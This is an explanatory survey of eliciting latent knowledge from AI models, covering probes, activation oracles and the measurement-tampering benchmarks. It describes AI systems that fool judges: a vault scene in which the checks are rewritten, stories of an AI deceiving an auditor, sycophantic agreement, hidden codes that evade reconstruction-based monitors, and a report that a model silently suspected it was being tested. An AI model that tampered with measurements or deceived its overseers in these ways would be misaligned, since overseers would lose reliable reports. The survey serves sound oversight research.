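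The methods also judged whether public political statements were factually correct. The judgments of almost every method, including the easy-to-hard one, tracked the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

Encouragingly, a classifier trained only on comparisons of numbers could also separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, it scored a safe sequence higher than a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 50% for guessing. This suggests that the larger model had learned a fairly general concept in pretraining that the easy labels could pick out.

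The easy labels were correct, so they contained no judge's errors to learn. The failures came from other concepts that were more prominent than truth, including somebody's opinion. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, and those might do better or worse.

### A vault made of Python code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI safety group Redwood Research, contains the closest laboratory version of the SmartVault. The vault is a Python list that initially contains a diamond. Each scene is a short program in which a protector and a robber take turns changing the list or the code around it. Three measurements then check the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest object, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond.

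In one scene, the protector puts a hard rock in the vault and rewrites two of the three checks so that they always give the result expected for a diamond. The robber takes the diamond, but all three checks still indicate that it is there because the rock passes the third, a hardness test.

The training data contain 5,000 trusted scenes, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted scenes, all the measurements indicate that the diamond is present when it is gone. Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements. The challenge was then to turn this model into a classifier that gives higher scores to scenes with a real diamond than to successful fakes, without any labels for the fakes.

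The experiment was designed so that the judge's errors could be learned, since the predictor had learned to forecast the measurements, including false ones. A classifier could therefore get every trusted scene right by reporting what the measurements would show. A classifier could also learn whether the diamond was really there, since one trained on the true answers did well. This depended on pretraining, because such a classifier did much worse with models that had seen little code.

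One of the best methods used failed tampering. If the measurements in a scene disagree, somebody has probably tampered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish these scenes from trusted ones, then used it to look for tampering in scenes where all the measurements agree. Another method learned to tell trusted scenes with a diamond from untrusted scenes that appear to have one, in the hope that fakes would look stranger than real cases. Here are the results on the vault and three other datasets, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

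| Dataset | Hidden question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python vault | Is the diamond still there? | The two best methods scored 0.93 and 0.91 |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Did the AI earn the money or fool the auditor? | The best method beat simple ones but was far from perfect |
| Texts with a list of editing rules | Does the text meet the condition of the last rule? | The best method beat simple ones but fell short of training on true answers |
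| Programs with test cases | Is the program correct, or does it only pass the tests? | No method clearly beat the simplest ones |

In the stories, training only on trusted cases, which were easy and correctly labeled, led some classifiers to score well below 0.5, so they tended to favor the fakes.

The vault result is good evidence that a model's knowledge of tampering can be used without labels for tampering. But Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the best methods came to matching a classifier trained on true answers, and they call the vault their least realistic dataset. The method that looks for disagreement also needs robbers who sometimes fail, because if every robber fooled all the measurements at once, there would be no inconsistent scenes to learn from. And nobody in these experiments searched for plans that would fool the classifier, whereas the SmartVault's own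 planning system would.

### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds a description of the judge to each training example, so the model can learn from imperfect judgments how the judge affects the reward. After training, the researchers describe a better judge than any in the training data and hope the model will give answers that this judge would reward.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters checks a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. The judge's suggestibility, *s*, determines the reward for agreeing with the user.

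| User's answer | Reward if the model calls it correct | Reward if the model calls it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

During training, *s* ranges evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. Without a description of the judge, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it. With the description, the model can learn to agree when *s* is above 1 and tell the truth when it is below. For the test, the researchers described a judge with no suggestibility.

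| Training | Accuracy | Wrongly agreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the judge | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct descriptions | 73.8% | 21.6% |

With correct descriptions, results varied widely around the average. The model learned to follow the description in six of the nine training runs but kept agreeing with the user in the other three.

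In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on slanted responses to political questions, each labeled as progressive or conservative. They then asked the model for unbiased responses. Another AI model judged the responses even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels recovered a little less than half of what it lost when trained without them.

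In both experiments, the judges' errors were learnable. The method depends on this because the model has to connect each error with the description of the judge. The models also had all or most of the right concepts before training. A model of this size can do one-digit addition, and the political model was more even-handed before training than after.

The arithmetic result also required less generalization than it may seem, because the judge already rewarded the truth for half of the training range and the model only had to extend that pattern. Engineers could similarly label each judgment about the vault with how much the judge could see, then ask for the verdict of a judge who sees everything. But no training example would come from such a judge, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* acknowledges that a model may interpret a description in terms of the judges in its training data. A reporter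 that did this would be better informed but would still be a human simulator.

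## Looking for a model's beliefs in its internal states

Two reporters can give the same answers for different reasons, and those reasons may be visible inside the network. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues covers only training that depends on behavior, so evidence from a model's internal states might distinguish the two reporters. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and researchers can record all of them.

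The simplest tool for reading activations is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict one thing from them, such as whether the statement the model has just read is true. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and output "yes" if the total is above a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a statement's activations lie along that direction, the more likely the probe rates it to be true.

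A linear probe is too simple to work out what a viewer would conclude from a video, so it can report that conclusion only if the predictor has already computed it. But a predictor that models people probably does compute it, and then the direction that represents the viewer's conclusion fits the training labels as well as the direction that represents whether the diamond is there.

### Searching without labels

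A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find the direction for truth without any labels (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022). Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

They write out each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both. The two versions differ in their last word, and they also differ in that one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. They then search for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> of being true, with the smallest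 average penalty

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalizes pairs that don't sum to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.25.

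The penalty stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped throughout, so the search sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. In their tests, the researchers used whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy. They noted that conjunctions could in principle identify the false group. Joining one statement from each group with "and" always produces a false statement, so the group it falls into is the false one.

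On ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after correcting for their tendency to favor one answer, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. A more relevant test put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method still found the right answer 83.8% of the time. The activations can therefore contain a correct answer that the model doesn't give.

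### Other features that pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly, although Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to do so. For example, a probe could answer "yes" to every question about a scene filmed on a Tuesday and "no" to every other question. Its two probabilities would always be 1 and 0, so its penalty would be zero. Here are four probes applied to a scene, filmed on a Tuesday, in which a robber takes the diamond behind a flawless false picture.

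| What the probe tracks | "The diamond is there" | "The diamond is gone" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the predictor represents | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What viewers conclude | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether it was Tuesday | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express all these features, or that a search will find them. Which feature the search finds depends on an inductive bias, as with the two reporters, and in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments the bias was toward whatever stood out most in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

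In the first experiment, a language model with 70 billion parameters read film reviews, and the search was supposed to find probes that detected whether each review was positive. The researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes perfectly predicted which word came last.

Next they added a random opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, they left Alice's opinion of the text out of the prompt and explained only that she always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search then gave Alice's answer for companies and the right answer for everything else. The probes differed only in their random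 starting weights. Two simpler methods, which look for the main groups or the largest variation in the activations, mostly gave the right answers here.

In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matched the one in the answer. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about how models represent other people's beliefs, though the search still failed to find the truth.

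The logical conditions also seem to have contributed little to the results. The method that finds the largest variation doesn't use them, yet its answers matched those of contrast-consistent search more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would predict.

Burns had suggested elsewhere that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there could be many. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text on the internet. Stricter logical tests probably wouldn't exclude these features, since a group's beliefs can be about as consistent as anyone's, and the viewers in the vault example would pass the conjunction test too.

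### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created models whose answers were sometimes false in a known way. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When the prompt names Bob, the model should reject 21 + 35 = 56 and accept 21 + 35 = 66. They trained each of eight base models on each of twelve sets of questions, which produced 96 quirky models.

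The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The training labels fit "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" equally well, because the two are the same for Alice. They differ for Bob, so this is a small version of the choice between the honest reporter and the human simulator.

In the middle layers, the probes usually tracked the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and then applied to Bob's hardest ones. The best method scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 and one trained on correct labels scored 0.87, so the method recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

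The choice of layer mattered a great deal. In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, presumably because the model was preparing its answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on questions like those in training. This rule needs no labels for Bob's questions, so engineers could apply it where they can't check the answers.

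Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, and 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's. Questions nobody could answer made it worse, although working without labels was supposed to let it learn from them. However, when it did well on Alice's questions, it rarely switched to copying the output for Bob.

The researchers also tried to detect untruthful answers without correcting them. They recorded the usual pattern of probe readings across all layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of about 0.95. A similar method could help the vault's owners, although an unusual plan isn't necessarily dishonest.

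These results are encouraging because training favored the truth even though the model's own output also fit the training data perfectly. But that output takes shape late in the computation, so an early layer could avoid it. A predictor might represent what viewers will conclude as early as it represents the diamond's location, since both are facts about the scene. In that case, choosing an earlier layer wouldn't separate them.

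### When an internal state counts as a belief

A probe can be accurate without detecting anything like a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions, each of which an internal state can satisfy to varying degrees.

The first is *accuracy*, meaning that the state should usually be right about questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Accuracy can't be enough on its own, because the test questions need settled answers, and on such questions it can't distinguish a state that represents being true from one that represents being true and easy to verify online, or being true and widely believed in the West. The two philosophers had earlier tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between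 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations.

*Coherence* requires that the state be logically consistent and stay the same when we rephrase a statement. We can test this even on questions nobody can answer. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either odd or even, though nobody knows which. But many features besides belief are coherent, as the table of probes showed.

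*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the state works for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, a probe trained on questions we can check would be no guide to questions we can't. Other researchers found that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

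The last condition is *use*, which means the model should rely on the state as a belief when it decides what to write. Researchers can test this by changing the state. If they push a model's activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" toward those for a false statement, and it then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, the state was probably guiding its advice. But a truthful speaker and a liar both benefit from true beliefs, so we can't always say how a belief should affect a model's words without knowing what the model is trying to do.

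The predictor's representation of what viewers will conclude could meet all four conditions. It is accurate wherever people can check, and coherent if the viewers' conclusions are. It might work in the same way for questions about the diamond, the door and the guard. The predictor also uses it to forecast what people will do. In a sense the representation should meet the conditions, because the predictor does have beliefs about the viewers, but we could mistake these for beliefs about the diamond.

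A more specific test of use might separate them. If engineers change the state that represents the diamond, the predictor should forecast a different reading from a scale under the pedestal. If they change the state that represents the viewers' opinion, only its forecasts of what people say and do should change. Herrmann and Levinstein don't discuss this test, but their condition allows it. The test would be weakest in the cases where it matters most, which are thefts so well hidden that the missing diamond never affects anything else in the forecast.

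### Labels that predict one another

More recent methods search for the complete set of answers that a model rates as most coherent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses an algorithm called internal coherence maximization. The algorithm has a pretrained model label a set of questions, corrects any contradictions, and divides the questions into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, and that copy relabels the group. Repeating this gradually produces labels that predict one another well.

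*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that such methods have matched training on correct labels, and it connects them with simplicity. The coherence of a set of answers is its joint probability under the pretrained model. Maximizing that probability is the same as minimizing description length in a code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable answers. Suppose the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 90% on average, given the labels before it. The set then takes about 15 bits to describe. A set of 100 labels averaging 80% takes about 32 bits, so the first set is about 130,000 times as probable under the prior.

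This method is a concrete way to measure simplicity in the predictor's own language. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available prior because it comes closest to the process that produced its data. But that process was largely people writing, so a common misconception may fit the model's predictions as well as the truth does. The method also involves human supervision if we count pretraining. Canavan and colleagues found that such methods often followed a statement's political leaning or a character's opinion, which is what we would expect if several sets of answers are coherent.

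### Putting activations into words

A probe answers only one question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains placeholder positions followed by a question in plain English, and the researchers add recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at those positions.

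The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the original model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions with known answers, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle predicted the words before or after the passage that produced the activations, a task that requires no labels.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that had been trained further on information that never appeared in the prompt. One kind of model hints at a secret word without ever saying it. Another was trained on invented biographies, and the oracle had to name, for example, Maria Silva's favorite food from the activations produced by a sentence containing only her name.

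| Task | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states |
| State a secret instruction hidden in coded text | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads internal states |
| Recall facts about invented people, open models | About 14% | About 5% without oracle training |

An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35% accuracy on the invented people. These tasks are far from the training examples, so the oracles have learned something general about reading activations. But they still answered most questions wrong on two of the three tasks, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess without indicating doubt.

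In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) worked on these weaknesses. They had another model cut written chains of reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions, with several smaller changes, raised the overall score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The answers became more specific, which at first exposed more invented details. Further changes raised the score for avoiding such details from 68.8% to 84.6%.

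Asking repeatedly also helped. On a version of the secret-word task, the oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases were left. Repetition exposes guesses because they vary, but it wouldn't expose a reader that always reported what people would conclude, since that reader would give the same answer every time.

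*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models without labels for what the activations mean. One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

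Anthropic, where the researchers work, used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It found cases where the model seemed to suspect a test without saying so. The researchers couldn't check this directly, because nobody can observe what a model believes, but the signs appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use and became rarer when the tests were more realistic. In another check, they edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and turned the change back into activations, and the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. Some descriptions contain false details, such as naming a king the text never mentioned, though the general theme is usually right.

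A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. It still uses one linear map per layer, so it is less able to produce an answer the model doesn't represent than the unrestricted maps that can match almost any algorithm to a network.

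Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. But the vault's owners need a monitor that doesn't miss even one well-hidden theft, and the invented details and confident guesses are a good reason not to make today's tools the main safeguard.

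### Activation readers as reporters

An activation oracle is almost exactly the reporter that Christiano and colleagues described in 2021, so training could likewise produce one that translates honestly or one that fits the training questions in some other way.

Researchers have already found a version of the dishonest solution, which they call *text inversion*. The oracle reconstructs the text that produced the activations and answers from that, as any reader could. This resembles a human simulator that recovers the video from the predictor and reasons about what it shows. The questions about invented people guard against text inversion because the text contains only a name, not the answers. Bauer and colleagues also tried to make text inversion less useful during training, which was possible only because later text supplied the right answers. That method would not work for the vault's worst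 scenes, where no later text or video shows where the diamond went.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a related criticism of readers that learn from labeled questions. Researchers can train such a reader only where they can find out what the activations contain, so everything else depends on how it generalizes. The paper's own method closely resembles the prize-contest proposal to test a reporter by how well a second AI can guess the predictor's state from the reporter's answers, and it could fail in the same way, through a code hidden in the wording. The reward for reconstruction doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, or even related to what the activations mean. In practice, a prior keeps them readable and meaningful. Both models first learn from ordinary summaries of text, and training penalizes the describer for drifting too far from its starting point.

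Even a description with no hidden code could leave out the diamond. If the diamond's location accounts for only a tiny share of the variation in the activations, mentioning it would barely improve the reconstruction, and a description of what the camera shows might receive nearly the same reward.

A linear probe can't reproduce a viewer's reasoning, so there are fewer alternatives to an honest probe. The main one is a probe that reads a direction the predictor already uses to represent the viewers' opinion. Engineers can look for that direction separately, for example by training a second probe to predict what people say in scenes where they are known to be wrong. If the two probes use the same direction, the first is probably a human simulator. This test requires at least a few known mistakes, but they don't have to be about the diamond.

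Checking an activation oracle's honesty by reading its activations would require another reader, whose honesty would also be in question. An intervention like the test with the scale can avoid this regress because its result is a forecast that engineers can read for themselves.
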